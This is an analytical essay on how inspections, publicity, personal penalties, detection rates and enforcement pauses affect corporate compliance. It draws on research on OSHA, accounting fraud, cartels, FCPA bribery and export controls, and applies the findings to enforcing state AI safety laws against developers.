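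In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) analyzed 80 effects from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures deterred both companies and individuals more consistently. They recommended regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, backed by other interventions.

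These reviews give only modest support for combining measures. In the 2014 review, the average correlation between combined measures and company compliance was 0.11, which would account for about 1% of the variation between companies. Weaker study designs in that review tended to produce larger effects. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises such reviews, rates its confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues as "high" but in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues as "low".

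The weak results for punitive sanctions are also hard to interpret. Authorities tend to fine the worst offenders, so fined companies can look worse than others even if the fines improved their behavior. Many fines were small, and Simpson and colleagues note that companies usually faced a low risk of detection and often paid less than the cost of the harm they had caused. The studies are therefore weak evidence about how a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would affect companies.

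### What inspections and publicity do

Better evidence comes from workplace safety, where the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some sites for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected California workplaces with 409 similar ones that OSHA had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable change in sales, employment or business survival.

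OSHA selected the sites at random, but the researchers didn't know the full list it had drawn from, so they had to build their own comparison group. The US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" for this reason. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study of a different OSHA program, found a similar effect. Each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

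Part of this improvement may come from information rather than deterrence. An inspector who points out a missing guardrail tells the owner what to fix, as well as giving the owner a reason to fear the next visit. A developer that skips a test it promised to run already knows what it did wrong, so it would learn less from an inspection. A regulator could also double its inspections and achieve little if its staff overlooked the worst violations or lacked the power to impose a serious penalty.

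The timing of inspections affects behavior too. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) studied US nursing homes, where inspections are officially unannounced but fairly regular. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and patient survival fell and rose with it. In the paper's model, making the timing unpredictable produced as much extra effort as inspecting 10% more often. Illinois's yearly audit of AI developers could have the same weakness if the auditor mainly examines what the company is doing around the audit date.

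Inspections can also deter companies that inspectors never visit. China's securities authorities randomly inspected some companies that had applied to list their shares. According to *Public Enforcement and Initial Public Offering Reporting Quality in Weak Institutional Environments*, the program discouraged later applicants from submitting poor financial reports, but it also led to the rejection of some companies that may have deserved approval.

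It is less clear whether document reviews work as well as site visits, which matters because the state AI laws rely heavily on documents. *A Randomized Experiment of Offsite Compliance Monitoring Activities in Environmental Regulations* is a planned, registered trial comparing the two at about 126 facilities.

Publicity is a cheaper way to influence companies that inspectors never reach. In 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to appear in the local newspaper.

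In the 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector as a penalized workplace and within five kilometers of it. These workplaces had 0.45 fewer violations on average if the penalty was just above the cutoff than if it was just below. OSHA didn't follow its rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release was therefore about 0.45/0.26, or 1.7 fewer violations, a drop of 73%. The effect disappeared when Johnson tested false cutoffs. Crossing the real cutoff also reduced serious accidents.

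In the published version, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the deterrent effect of one press release. The draft's estimate was at least 40, but it counted only workplaces within five kilometers. Both figures are high partly because inspections were a weak deterrent, since OSHA inspected less than 1% of workplaces a year and the law limited its fines.

The press releases worked only in areas where labor unions were strong, but there they worked even at workplaces without a union. Johnson concluded that employers feared what their workers would do with the information. AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but rival companies are eager to hire them, so a developer may also worry about how its staff would react to a published violation. Pressure from customers is less certain, since the employers in Johnson's study responded mainly to their workers.

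### Who inside a company is deterred?

A company's shareholders bear the cost of a fine, but its managers decide whether to break the rule. Suppose a manager would receive a $1 million bonus for releasing a model on schedule, but could do so only by skipping a required test. As in the earlier examples, the detection rate is 10% per year and the manager discounts future losses at 15%. If the manager plans to leave in two years and can be punished only while still employed, each dollar of personal penalty has an expected present value of about 16 cents, so the penalty would have to be about $6.4 million to cancel out the bonus.

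If the manager could be penalized up to five years after the violation, a penalty of $3.5 million would be enough to deter them, and with no time limit, $2.5 million would be enough. A fine on the company may not deter the manager unless it affects their pay, shares or reputation.

Research on repeat offenders suggests that many companies treat fines as a tolerable expense. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin found that repeat offending among public US companies was rising. Repeat offenders were much larger than others but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. Size explains some of the repetition, because large companies have more employees who might break a rule. Lund and Sarin concluded that fines alone are unlikely to deter enough, and recommended penalties for guilty individuals and the executives who make their crimes possible.

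Only 27% of corporate leniency agreements come with a prosecution of any individual, according to *Jobs and Punishment*. *Recidivist Organizational Offenders and the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) explains that these deferred and non-prosecution agreements also let a company resolve charges without a conviction on its record, which makes it harder to punish as a repeat offender.

Under personal liability, the person who decides to break a rule would also bear the penalty. Lund and Sarin make a good case for trying it, but their data show only that fines on companies are weak deterrents, not that penalties on individuals work better. Simpson and colleagues found little sign that punitive sanctions reduced offending by individuals. The average correlation across eleven studies was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The experiment with overdue court fines is more encouraging, but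 the personal penalty in it was nearly certain, and a manager who skips a test has much less reason to expect one.

A clawback requires an executive to return pay. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States that correct their accounts have had to recover executives' excess incentive pay from the three preceding financial years, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A skipped safety test wouldn't normally require a correction to the accounts, so a developer would need a separate clawback for safety violations, and it would need to cover more than three years if discovery is slow.

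Companies that adopted clawbacks before the law required them may have been more careful to begin with, so it is hard to tell from their records whether clawbacks deter misconduct. A board may be reluctant to sue a former colleague to recover pay. To encourage recovery, the US Justice Department's Criminal Division started a pilot program in 2023 that reduced a company's fine by the amount it recovered from wrongdoers.

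Certification makes a named officer personally vouch for a statement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company to certify its financial reports, and provides for up to 20 years in prison for a willfully false certification. An officer of an AI developer could similarly certify that staff had run every test in the company's safety framework. Investigators would then know whom to question, and the officer would have a reason to check before signing. Sarbanes-Oxley introduced certification along with many other reforms, so the effect of certification alone is difficult to measure.

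The main objection to all of these measures is that they give managers more reason to hide violations. For the manager who faces a $2.5 million penalty with no time limit, the expected cost is $1 million at a detection rate of 10%. If deleting some logs cut the detection rate to 5%, the expected cost would fall to $625,000, so the deletion would be worth $375,000 to the manager. With a $25 million penalty, it would be worth $3.75 million.

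Certification has a similar problem, since an officer who can be punished only for knowingly lying may prefer not to ask questions. Requiring officers to make reasonable inquiries before signing would reduce this temptation, and a heavier penalty for destroying evidence would discourage concealment. Neither helps much if nobody looks at the records, so personal penalties are most useful when combined with audits or protections for employees who reveal what a manager has hidden.

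### How enforcement changes what companies believe

Managers don't know the true probability of detection, so they act on an estimate based on their own experience, advice from lawyers and news about other companies. An authority could double the true probability and deter nobody if companies didn't notice.

Two environmental studies that Johnson discusses suggest that companies learn from what happens to others. Thornton and colleagues (2005) surveyed 233 manufacturing firms and found that those that could recall more enforcement actions against other firms were more likely to say they had improved their own environmental performance, though firms that already cared about the subject may have paid more attention to the news. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that inspections leading to a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable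 effect on other facilities. An AI authority that finds violations but closes every case with a private warning may therefore do little to influence other developers.

The OSHA press releases seem to have worked differently, through fear of publicity rather than a new estimate of the risk of inspection. Johnson found that violations involving the hazards in the press releases fell no more than other violations, which suggests that managers hadn't simply learned that OSHA was cracking down on those hazards. The workplaces named in the press releases also improved more than others with nearly identical fines, although both groups already knew that OSHA enforced its rules. It may therefore be possible to deter companies by making the consequences of detection worse in ways they care about, without changing their beliefs about detection.

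*Enforcement Waves and Spillovers* (2024) documents that US enforcement actions for misleading financial reports come in waves within an industry. The first companies targeted in a wave lose the most share value in the short term, and their cases also have the largest effects on the share prices of other companies in the industry. Later targets lose less because investors have already learned from the earlier cases. Similarly, the first serious case against an AI developer would probably affect its competitors more than the fifth would.

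How long such effects last depends on what happens afterward. Johnson found that a press release reduced violations at nearby workplaces up to 36 months later. But in an earlier draft from 2014, Johnson found that the effects weakened the longer OSHA had been running the policy, perhaps because press releases had become familiar. Nursing homes relaxed much sooner because they could predict that the next inspection was some time away.

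A long period without audits can also make a company doubt whether the authority can carry them out. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models this process mathematically. As a simplified example, suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new authority can audit it, and that the risk of an audit is 20% each year if so. The company therefore starts with an estimated annual risk of 10%. After five years without an audit, Bayes' rule lowers this estimate to about 5%, and after ten years to about 2%, even if the authority is capable and has just not selected that company.

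In the model, an authority that becomes more willing to audit may still fail to restore deterrence, because the company doubts the authority's capacity rather than its intentions. A guaranteed minimum number of audits limits the problem. If the developer in the example knew that even a struggling authority had a 5% chance of auditing it each year, its estimate of the chance of an audit could never fall below 5%, however long it went without one.

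## How often is corporate wrongdoing caught, and does foreign bribery pay?

An authority that punishes ten companies a year might be catching nearly every violator or only one in a hundred. Its records would look the same either way, because they list only the companies it caught. The detection rates in the examples so far, such as 10% a year, were therefore assumptions.

Economists have tried to estimate how often several kinds of corporate wrongdoing are caught. Roughly a third of accounting fraud at large US companies seems to come to light. Price-fixing cartels have at most a 13% to 17% chance of being caught each year, and only about 6% of companies that bribe foreign officials may ever face a case. These estimates all depend on strong assumptions about the companies that weren't caught.

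### What the collapse of an auditor revealed

One way to count hidden violations is to study companies that suddenly came under such close scrutiny that they could hide almost nothing. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. One client was the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke late that year and led to Andersen's collapse. The other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for fraud before signing the accounts. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar frauds.

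Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the frauds began before the new scrutiny, it could expose them but not deter them.

Suppose that fraud came to light at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients, then 6% of the other companies committed fraud too. Since fraud came to light at only 2% of them, ordinary scrutiny detects one fraud in three.

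The actual ratio depended on what the researchers counted as fraud. It was 29% for fraud that auditors detected, 34% for corrections of accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 47% for fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits, and 52% for accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. Dyck and colleagues trusted the two lower figures more, because a new auditor is well placed to find that kind of misconduct. They combined these two into a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. On that basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

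The evidence supports fairly well the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. They did no worse on eight measures of actual or likely fraud between 1998 and 2000. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed fraud from 2004 to 2006, after the special attention to Andersen's clients had faded.

It is less plausible that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients, since about a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who moved to another firm. If some of their frauds stayed hidden, the true detection share is below the estimate of a third. The estimate is also too high if the Enron scandal made auditors and regulators stricter with all companies.

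Other weaknesses could push the estimate either way. It relies on few cases, including only 21 frauds that auditors detected, and the frauds are allegations that companies settled without a court deciding whether anyone meant to deceive. It is also a share of all frauds, so converting it to a yearly detection rate requires assuming how long a fraud has to come to light. If that period is five years, a one-third chance of detection corresponds to about 8% a year. If it is only the 25 months that the researchers observed, the rate is about 19%.

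Listed companies must pay an outside auditor to check their accounts every year, and short sellers can make money by finding what the auditor missed. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, no US law requires an outsider to check whether an AI developer ran the tests in its safety framework. A one-in-three chance of detection is therefore probably too optimistic for a skipped assessment.

### What the lifespan of cartels reveals

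A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up a market. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that a US cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indictment in a given year. They based this on how long known cartels had lasted. If the authorities catch 15% of cartels each year, and nothing else ends them, the average cartel will last 1/0.15, or about 6.7 years, so a researcher who knows the average duration can calculate the yearly detection rate.

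Later researchers applied the method elsewhere. Combe and colleagues (2008) estimated about 13% from 86 European convictions, and Ivaldi and colleagues (2015) estimated 24% from more than 200 cartels in developing countries. Other economists have often used 15% to judge whether fines for price-fixing are high enough.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, showed that this use of the figure is a mistake, and admitted that one of them had made it too. Cartels also collapse by themselves, for example when a member cheats or the market changes, so the average duration reflects the chance that a cartel ends for any reason. If an active cartel has a yearly chance c of collapsing and d of being discovered, its yearly chance of ending is c + d − cd, and the average duration in years is one divided by that.

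Suppose cartels have a 10% chance of collapse and a 6% chance of discovery each year. They will last 6.5 years on average, the same as if the chance of collapse were 1% and the chance of discovery 14.5%. If the authorities never find a cartel after it has collapsed, they will eventually catch 35% of cartels in the first case and 93% in the second. Researchers can't tell from the durations of known cartels which case is closer to the truth, so 15% is only an upper limit on the annual chance of discovery.

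Harrington and Wei showed that discovered cartels are not necessarily shorter-lived than the rest, even though discovery cut them short. If all cartels face the same risks, the discovered ones are a representative sample, so their average duration matches that of all cartels. In reality, some cartels are more stable or better hidden than others, which biases estimates based on discovered cartels. Harrington and Wei found that this bias was modest. After correcting for it, they put the chance that a cartel ends in a given year at 17%.

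The correction doesn't cover errors in dates. A cartel's official start is often the earliest date for which investigators have evidence, or a date the companies negotiated with them. If cartels actually start earlier, they last longer than the records show, and the true rate is even lower.

Cartels should also be easier to detect than a breach inside one company. Any member can confess in return for leniency, and customers may notice suspicious prices. And while a skipped safety test is over in a day, a cartel has to keep meeting and coordinating, which gives investigators more chances to catch it.

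### Is a bribe a good investment?

Whether breaking the law is profitable also depends on the gain and the full cost of getting caught. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, estimated all of these from the 143 FCPA bribery cases that US authorities brought against listed companies from 1978 to May 2013. They expressed each amount as a percentage of the company's market value (the total value of its shares).

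Karpoff and colleagues took the gain from bribery from case documents. The Justice Department and the SEC estimate how much a company earned from its bribes because the fine and the profits it must give up depend on that amount. After converting these estimates into market value, the researchers found that the average project won by bribery was worth 3.25% of the company. As a check, they looked at 62 cases in which the company had announced the contract before anyone outside knew about the bribe. The company's shares rose by an average of 3.3% on the day of the announcement.

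The bribes averaged 0.58% of market value, and each dollar paid to officials brought in about $5.60 from the projects before any penalty. Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2012) had estimated $11 per dollar in a study of 107 companies around the world.

Companies that the authorities caught lost 5.1% of their market value on average. Fines, legal and investigation costs, and payments for outside monitors accounted for 3.3 percentage points. Another 0.8 points came from investors learning that the accounts had been false. Karpoff and colleagues attributed the remaining 1.0 points, which the other costs couldn't explain, to damage to the companies' reputations.

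The chance of getting caught was the hardest figure to estimate. The researchers started with 6,857 companies that had sales abroad between 1975 and 2010, including 108 that the authorities had charged with bribery. They used a statistical model to find how those 108 differed from the rest. The charged companies tended to be large, to spend heavily on research and to sell in many countries, especially corrupt ones.

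The researchers then scored every company for each year and counted it as a bribe-payer if its score stayed above a threshold for five years in a row. They chose a threshold that gave equal weight to flagging innocent companies and missing known bribers. This produced 1,567 suspected bribers, or 23% of the companies. The authorities had charged 100 of them, which gives a 6.4% chance of getting caught.

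The expected profit from a bribe is the value of the project minus the bribe, minus the chance of getting caught times the resulting cost. As a percentage of the company's market value, that is 3.25 − 0.58 − (0.064 × 5.06), or 2.35%, so the average company had good reason to expect a profit. Companies that got caught lost 2.39% on average, but this loss came entirely from a small group also charged with accounting fraud.

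| | All cases | No accounting-fraud charges | With accounting-fraud charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with share-price data | 140 | 127 | 13 |
| Value of the project | 3.25% | 3.15% | 4.25% |
| Bribe | 0.58% | 0.36% | 2.75% |
| Fines, legal costs and monitoring | 3.27% | 2.66% | 9.31% |
| Correction of false accounts | 0.78% | 0.52% | 3.30% |
| Lost reputation | 1.01% | No significant loss | 18.79% |
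| Expected profit before the bribe | 2.35% | 2.64% | About −0.5% |
| Profit or loss once caught | −2.39% | +0.42% | −29.89% |

*Average percentages of the company's market value, from Karpoff and colleagues. The expected loss of about 0.5% follows from the other figures in its column and the 6.4% chance of getting caught.*

In 127 of the 140 bribery cases, the company faced no fraud charge, and on average it came out slightly ahead even after getting caught. At those costs, bribery would have stayed profitable on average even if detection had been certain. In the other 13 cases, the company also faced a fraud charge, and the losses were enormous. The fraud usually had little to do with the bribery, but news of both came out together, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects on the share price.

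### How much would it take to remove the gain?

Karpoff and colleagues calculated that, across all the cases, the total cost to a company would have to be 8.3 times as high to cancel the expected profit, or the chance of getting caught would have to rise from 6.4% to 52.8%. Part of that cost is legal fees and lost reputation, which governments don't control. If those stayed the same, fines and monitoring costs would have to be 22 times as high, or 38.5% of the company's market value.

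The same formula implies an even larger increase for the companies without fraud charges, whose total costs would have to be about 18 times as high if the chance of getting caught stayed at 6.4%.

These results are averages, and the typical case is quite different. Half of the projects were worth less than 0.08% of the company's market value, and half of the companies had direct costs above 1.2%. The two medians don't come from the same company, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But they suggest that most of the companies caught lost money on their bribes, while a minority won projects valuable enough to pull the average up. Raising every fine by the same factor would therefore be a poor response. Fines have to grow with the gain, and a fixed cap such as California's $1 million prevents this in the cases where companies stand to gain the most.

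The 6.4% figure is the weakest part of the study. Nobody knows whether the 1,467 companies that the researchers flagged but the authorities never charged really paid bribes. They resemble the companies that got caught, but that may only be because prosecutors focus mostly on large companies in corrupt markets. The model later identified 43 of 45 companies charged between mid-2013 and 2016. This shows that it can identify companies that prosecutors charge, but not whether the others it flagged paid bribes.

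The estimated chance of getting caught fell as low as 1.9% when the researchers classified companies in other ways, and rose to 7.5% when they gave more weight to avoiding false accusations. The conclusion that bribery paid on average is much more robust, since it holds for any chance of getting caught below 52.8%.

Estimates of how often the same kind of misconduct is caught can vary widely with the method used. Karpoff and colleagues cite a model by Zakolyukina (2013) in which 66% of chief executives manipulate earnings and 9% of those get caught. That is far below the one-third detection rate that Dyck and colleagues found for accounting fraud, though the two studies define misconduct differently.

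Versions of the bribery study also differ. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Should FCPA Sanctions Be Nine Times Larger?* discussed an earlier draft, in which penalties had to be 9.2 times as large or the chance of getting caught had to reach 58.5%. More importantly, Karpoff and colleagues called 6.4% the chance of getting caught in any given year in their own summary of the 2017 version, but in the paper it is the share of suspected bribers that ever faced a case.

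If 6.4% is the yearly chance of detection, the chance over a five-year bribery scheme would be 28%. If 6.4% is instead the total chance, and a scheme stays discoverable for ten years, the detection rate is only about 0.7% a year. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to offset the $50 million gain in the earlier example, even with no limitation period.

The findings on reputation suggest that public embarrassment will not make up for small fines. Bribery alone did no measurable damage to a company's dealings with its customers, suppliers and investors. Karpoff and colleagues compare it to breaking environmental rules, which also seems to do little harm to a company's reputation, whereas cheating customers or investors does a lot. A plausible explanation is that business partners care mainly about whether the company might cheat them.

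A skipped safety test may resemble bribery because it mostly endangers strangers. Lying to customers about how a model was tested would be closer to fraud, and could cost the developer much more. The comparison with bribery is loose, because a developer also has to consider how its staff would react. Still, the comparison makes it riskier to assume that exposure alone would cost a developer the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to deter the example violation.

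### Years between the bribe and the penalty

Karpoff and colleagues didn't discount penalties for delay, so their figures probably understate how profitable a bribe looked to the company at the time. The schemes in their sample lasted 5.4 years on average, and the investigation and settlement can take many more years.

TIGO Guatemala, a mobile phone company, made monthly cash payments to members of Guatemala's congress from 2012 to 2018, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026). In the first year, the bribes helped change the telecommunications law, and the company won a favorable 20-year contract for radio frequencies. Its majority owner, Millicom, reported suspicious payments to the Justice Department in 2015, but the other shareholder controlled the business and blocked Millicom's efforts to stop them. The department closed its investigation in 2018, then reopened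 it in 2020 after receiving new evidence from other sources. TIGO Guatemala agreed to pay $118 million in November 2025.

The settlement came 13 years after the first bribe. At the 15% discount rate used earlier, a dollar due in 13 years is worth 16 cents today, so a manager in 2012 who foresaw the exact penalty would have valued it at about $19 million. By the last bribe in 2018, the penalty was seven years away and each dollar of it was worth 38 cents. The delay therefore weakened deterrence most when the company was deciding whether to start paying bribes.

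Liberty Mutual, an American insurer, resolved its case faster. *Anti-corruption enforcement and compliance* (Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026) describes how its subsidiary in India paid $1.47 million in bribes to state-owned banks from 2017 to 2022. Liberty Mutual reported this to the Justice Department in March 2024, and in August 2025 the department declined to prosecute on condition that the company give up $4.7 million in profits. That was 17 months after the disclosure but eight years after the first bribe.

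Cases against individuals can take even longer. BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, settled a bribery case in March 2012. Jald Jensen, one of its sales managers, pleaded guilty only in October 2026, after police arrested him in Panama that May, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

### Does enforcement change what companies do?

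Stricter enforcement could lead a company to pay fewer bribes even if it still expects to profit from bribery. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the bribes that companies decided not to pay. Researchers have instead looked at share prices, where companies invest and how they supervise their staff.

Zeume (2016) studied the UK Bribery Act of 2010, which raised the penalties British companies could expect for bribery abroad. Companies operating in corrupt countries lost significant value when the UK adopted the law. Investors evidently expected the law to reduce these companies' profits, and the obvious explanation is that the companies would have to give up business won with bribes. But share prices would also have fallen if investors merely expected higher compliance costs, or thought honest companies would lose contracts to foreign rivals that still paid bribes. The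 result is good evidence that investors took the threat of penalties seriously, but weaker evidence that bribery declined.

US enforcement seems to affect where companies do business. Karpoff and colleagues cite Hines (1995), who found that enforcement reduced American companies' investment in other countries, though Graham (1984) had found no effect on their market shares abroad. A company that stays out of a corrupt country pays no bribes there, but it also gives up honest projects. It could instead stay and supervise its staff more closely. *Policeman for the World*, by Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, studied how FCPA enforcement beyond US borders affects both foreign investment and companies' internal controls.

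An AI regulator that counted only violations would face the same ambiguity. A drop could mean that developers were running the tests they had promised, or that they had become too cautious and dropped useful products.

Enforcement also varied widely over the FCPA's first decades. In a typical year between 1978 and 2006, US authorities brought one bribery case against a listed company. The number then rose to a peak of 22 in 2010. A company that started paying bribes in 2000 had little reason to expect the level of enforcement it faced ten years later. That change increased the penalties for old offenses, but a government can also reduce enforcement.

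### What happened when the United States paused enforcement?

On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA investigations and to review the existing ones. He argued in the order that excessive enforcement harmed American companies' ability to compete. Five days earlier, Attorney General Pamela Bondi had told prosecutors to concentrate on bribery that helps drug cartels and other international criminal organizations.

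The pause ended in June with new guidelines from Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche. Prosecutors are to give priority to cases that involve cartels or serious misconduct, harm identifiable American companies, or threaten national security. They must also focus on guilty individuals and consider how an investigation might disrupt a company's lawful business. Just Security's *A Year Later*, a review of the pause by a former US anti-corruption official, reports that the department dropped about half of its active FCPA investigations as a result, and also cut the number of prosecutors in the sections responsible.

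Foreign bribery enforcement fell sharply in 2025, to the lowest level since the law firm WilmerHale began counting in 2010. Its *FCPA Year-in-Review* lists seven Justice Department actions, only two of them against companies, plus the agreement with Liberty Mutual, and no SEC actions. Miller & Chevalier, which includes only settled corporate cases and leaves out declinations, counted one, the TIGO Guatemala settlement. The Justice Department also gave several companies, including ABB and Honeywell, early release from obligations in older settlements.

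Enforcement continued in 2026 on a smaller scale. In March, the Justice Department declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical technology company that had reported bribes by its US subsidiary, but made it give up about $1.2 million in profits. In July, the Scoular Company, an American agricultural business, agreed to pay $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials at the border. Prosecutors said some of the money had benefited people connected to cartels, though the company didn't know this.

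Cases against individuals also continued, with mixed results. A jury convicted a former coal company executive in February, but in April a judge threw out another defendant's conviction from the previous year. In October, a former Sicpa executive pleaded guilty over bribery in Brazil and agreed to forfeit $14.85 million, according to MLex's *Former Sicpa executive to forfeit $14.8 million after plea*.

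The SEC has retreated further. Segall and colleagues report that it closed long-running corruption investigations into five companies, including the medical device maker Stryker. In 2026 it used the FCPA's accounting rules against two companies that it accused of misstating their results, but neither case involved bribery.

There is little evidence yet on how companies have responded to the pause in enforcement. Just Security's reviewer concluded in March 2026 that nobody could say for certain whether companies had become more corrupt, although some had reported more requests for bribes. Published studies of earlier enforcement can't answer this either, because the pause also changed what companies expect from the next government.

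Compliance officers told the reviewer that the FCPA has a five-year limitation period, so a later administration could still prosecute bribes paid during this one. For a bribe paid in March 2025, the deadline would be March 2030, a little over a year after the next inauguration in January 2029. A careful company with a large compliance department may find this argument persuasive. The reviewer was more worried about companies that obey the law only when they see a real risk of getting caught.

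If a government stops enforcing the rules, deterrence depends on the next government. Suppose enforcement stops for four years, and the developer in the earlier example skips its assessment on the first day of the pause. As before, it gains $50 million, the detection rate is 10% a year, the discount rate is 15% and the limitation period is five years. If someone keeps the evidence that surfaces during the pause and the next government uses it immediately, the penalty needed to deter the developer rises from $175 million to about $234 million. If the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the next government will resume enforcement, the necessary penalty doubles to almost $470 million.

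The result is far worse if nobody gathers evidence during the pause, because only a discovery in the fifth year could then lead to a penalty. With the same 50% chance that enforcement resumes, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion. Losing investigators can therefore do more damage than the delay. Even if a new government reverses the policy in a day, it can't quickly replace experienced staff or recover messages that a company deleted three years earlier.

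Political influence on FCPA enforcement may also predate 2025. Cohen and Li (2024), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, found that the probability of actions against foreign companies rose by over 21% before Senate elections, with no such increase for American multinationals in the same states. The cases brought before elections also tended to be weaker. When an earlier draft appeared, the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson flatly rejected the idea in *Do Individual US Senators Manipulate the Timing of FCPA Enforcement Actions?* (2022). The pattern is disputed, but the 2025 pause showed that a government can change the expected penalty for violations that companies have already committed.

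Other authorities can provide some protection against this. French prosecutors worked with the Justice Department on the Balt case, and Britain, France and Switzerland have set up their own anti-corruption task force. But for many years the United States brought more bribery cases than all other countries combined, so other authorities have a large gap to fill. AI developers are somewhat more likely to face several enforcers, since the European Commission and the attorneys general of three US states can each act independently.

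California's short limitation period makes its law especially vulnerable to a pause. If the attorney general has one year from the violation to sue, a two-year pause would permanently excuse any violations developers committed in its first year.

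## What does the enforcement of export controls show?

US authorities cut back on foreign bribery cases in 2025 but increased penalties for illegal exports. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, civil and criminal penalties in export cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. There is no good evidence yet that fewer restricted goods reach China as a result.

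Export controls avoid one weakness of the state AI laws because the maximum fine rises with the value of the illegal sale. A company that stands to gain more from a violation therefore risks a larger fine.

### How BIS sets a fine

According to *Penalties*, BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for transactions below about $187,000.

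Civil liability is strict, so BIS can fine a company that didn't know it was breaking the law. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), reserves criminal penalties for people who act "willfully", but its clause on civil fines has no such condition. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million.

Intent still affects the size of a civil fine. BIS's penalty guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, separate "egregious" cases from the rest, mainly by how deliberate the violation was, how much managers knew and how much it harmed national security or foreign policy. The starting figure for the fine can be as high as the statutory maximum in an egregious case, but only as high as the value of the transaction in other cases. Both limits fall by half if the company reported the violation itself. Isolated mistakes often lead to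 only a warning letter. In fiscal year 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative penalty cases.

A BIS notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists two other civil sanctions. The agency can revoke a company's export licenses, or it can issue a denial order, which bans the company from exporting any controlled items and makes it illegal for other businesses to take part in that company's exports.

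### The Applied Materials case

Applied Materials, a Californian company, makes machines for chip factories. One of its largest Chinese customers was the chipmaker SMIC, which bought about $1.4 billion of its equipment between 2016 and 2020. On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a license to send SMIC certain items, because of the risk of military use. That December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that nobody may supply with controlled American items without a license.

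The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials had built the main modules in Massachusetts and shipped them straight to China. It now began to build them partly in Massachusetts and send them with the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them and shipped them to SMIC. Staff had discussed this plan since the spring of 2020, when they expected restrictions on some customers. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

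The company's trade compliance group reasoned that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and made them foreign products. The rules did not cover foreign products that contained little enough controlled American content. The group's checklist for substantial transformation relied heavily on hours of labor. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a machine passed the checklist.

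BIS rejected the argument because substantial transformation is a test from customs law that doesn't appear in the export rules. Production had started in the United States, and nearly all the parts for finishing the machines came from there, so the agency considered the machines American wherever the company finished them.

Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that companies widely used the substantial transformation test to decide whether a product was of U.S. origin, as Applied Materials did. It adds that the export rules don't define "U.S. origin" and that BIS had given very little public guidance. BIS described the company's view as a misunderstanding. But the company also had a strong financial incentive to read the rules this way. Its executives were waiting for licenses while foreign competitors offered SMIC immediate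 delivery, and they knew that losing all of SMIC's business would cost more than $1 billion a year.

Strict liability makes a company bear the risk that its convenient reading of a rule is wrong, which gives it a reason to ask the regulator first. AI safety frameworks that promise testing only "where appropriate" will also leave room for convenient readings.

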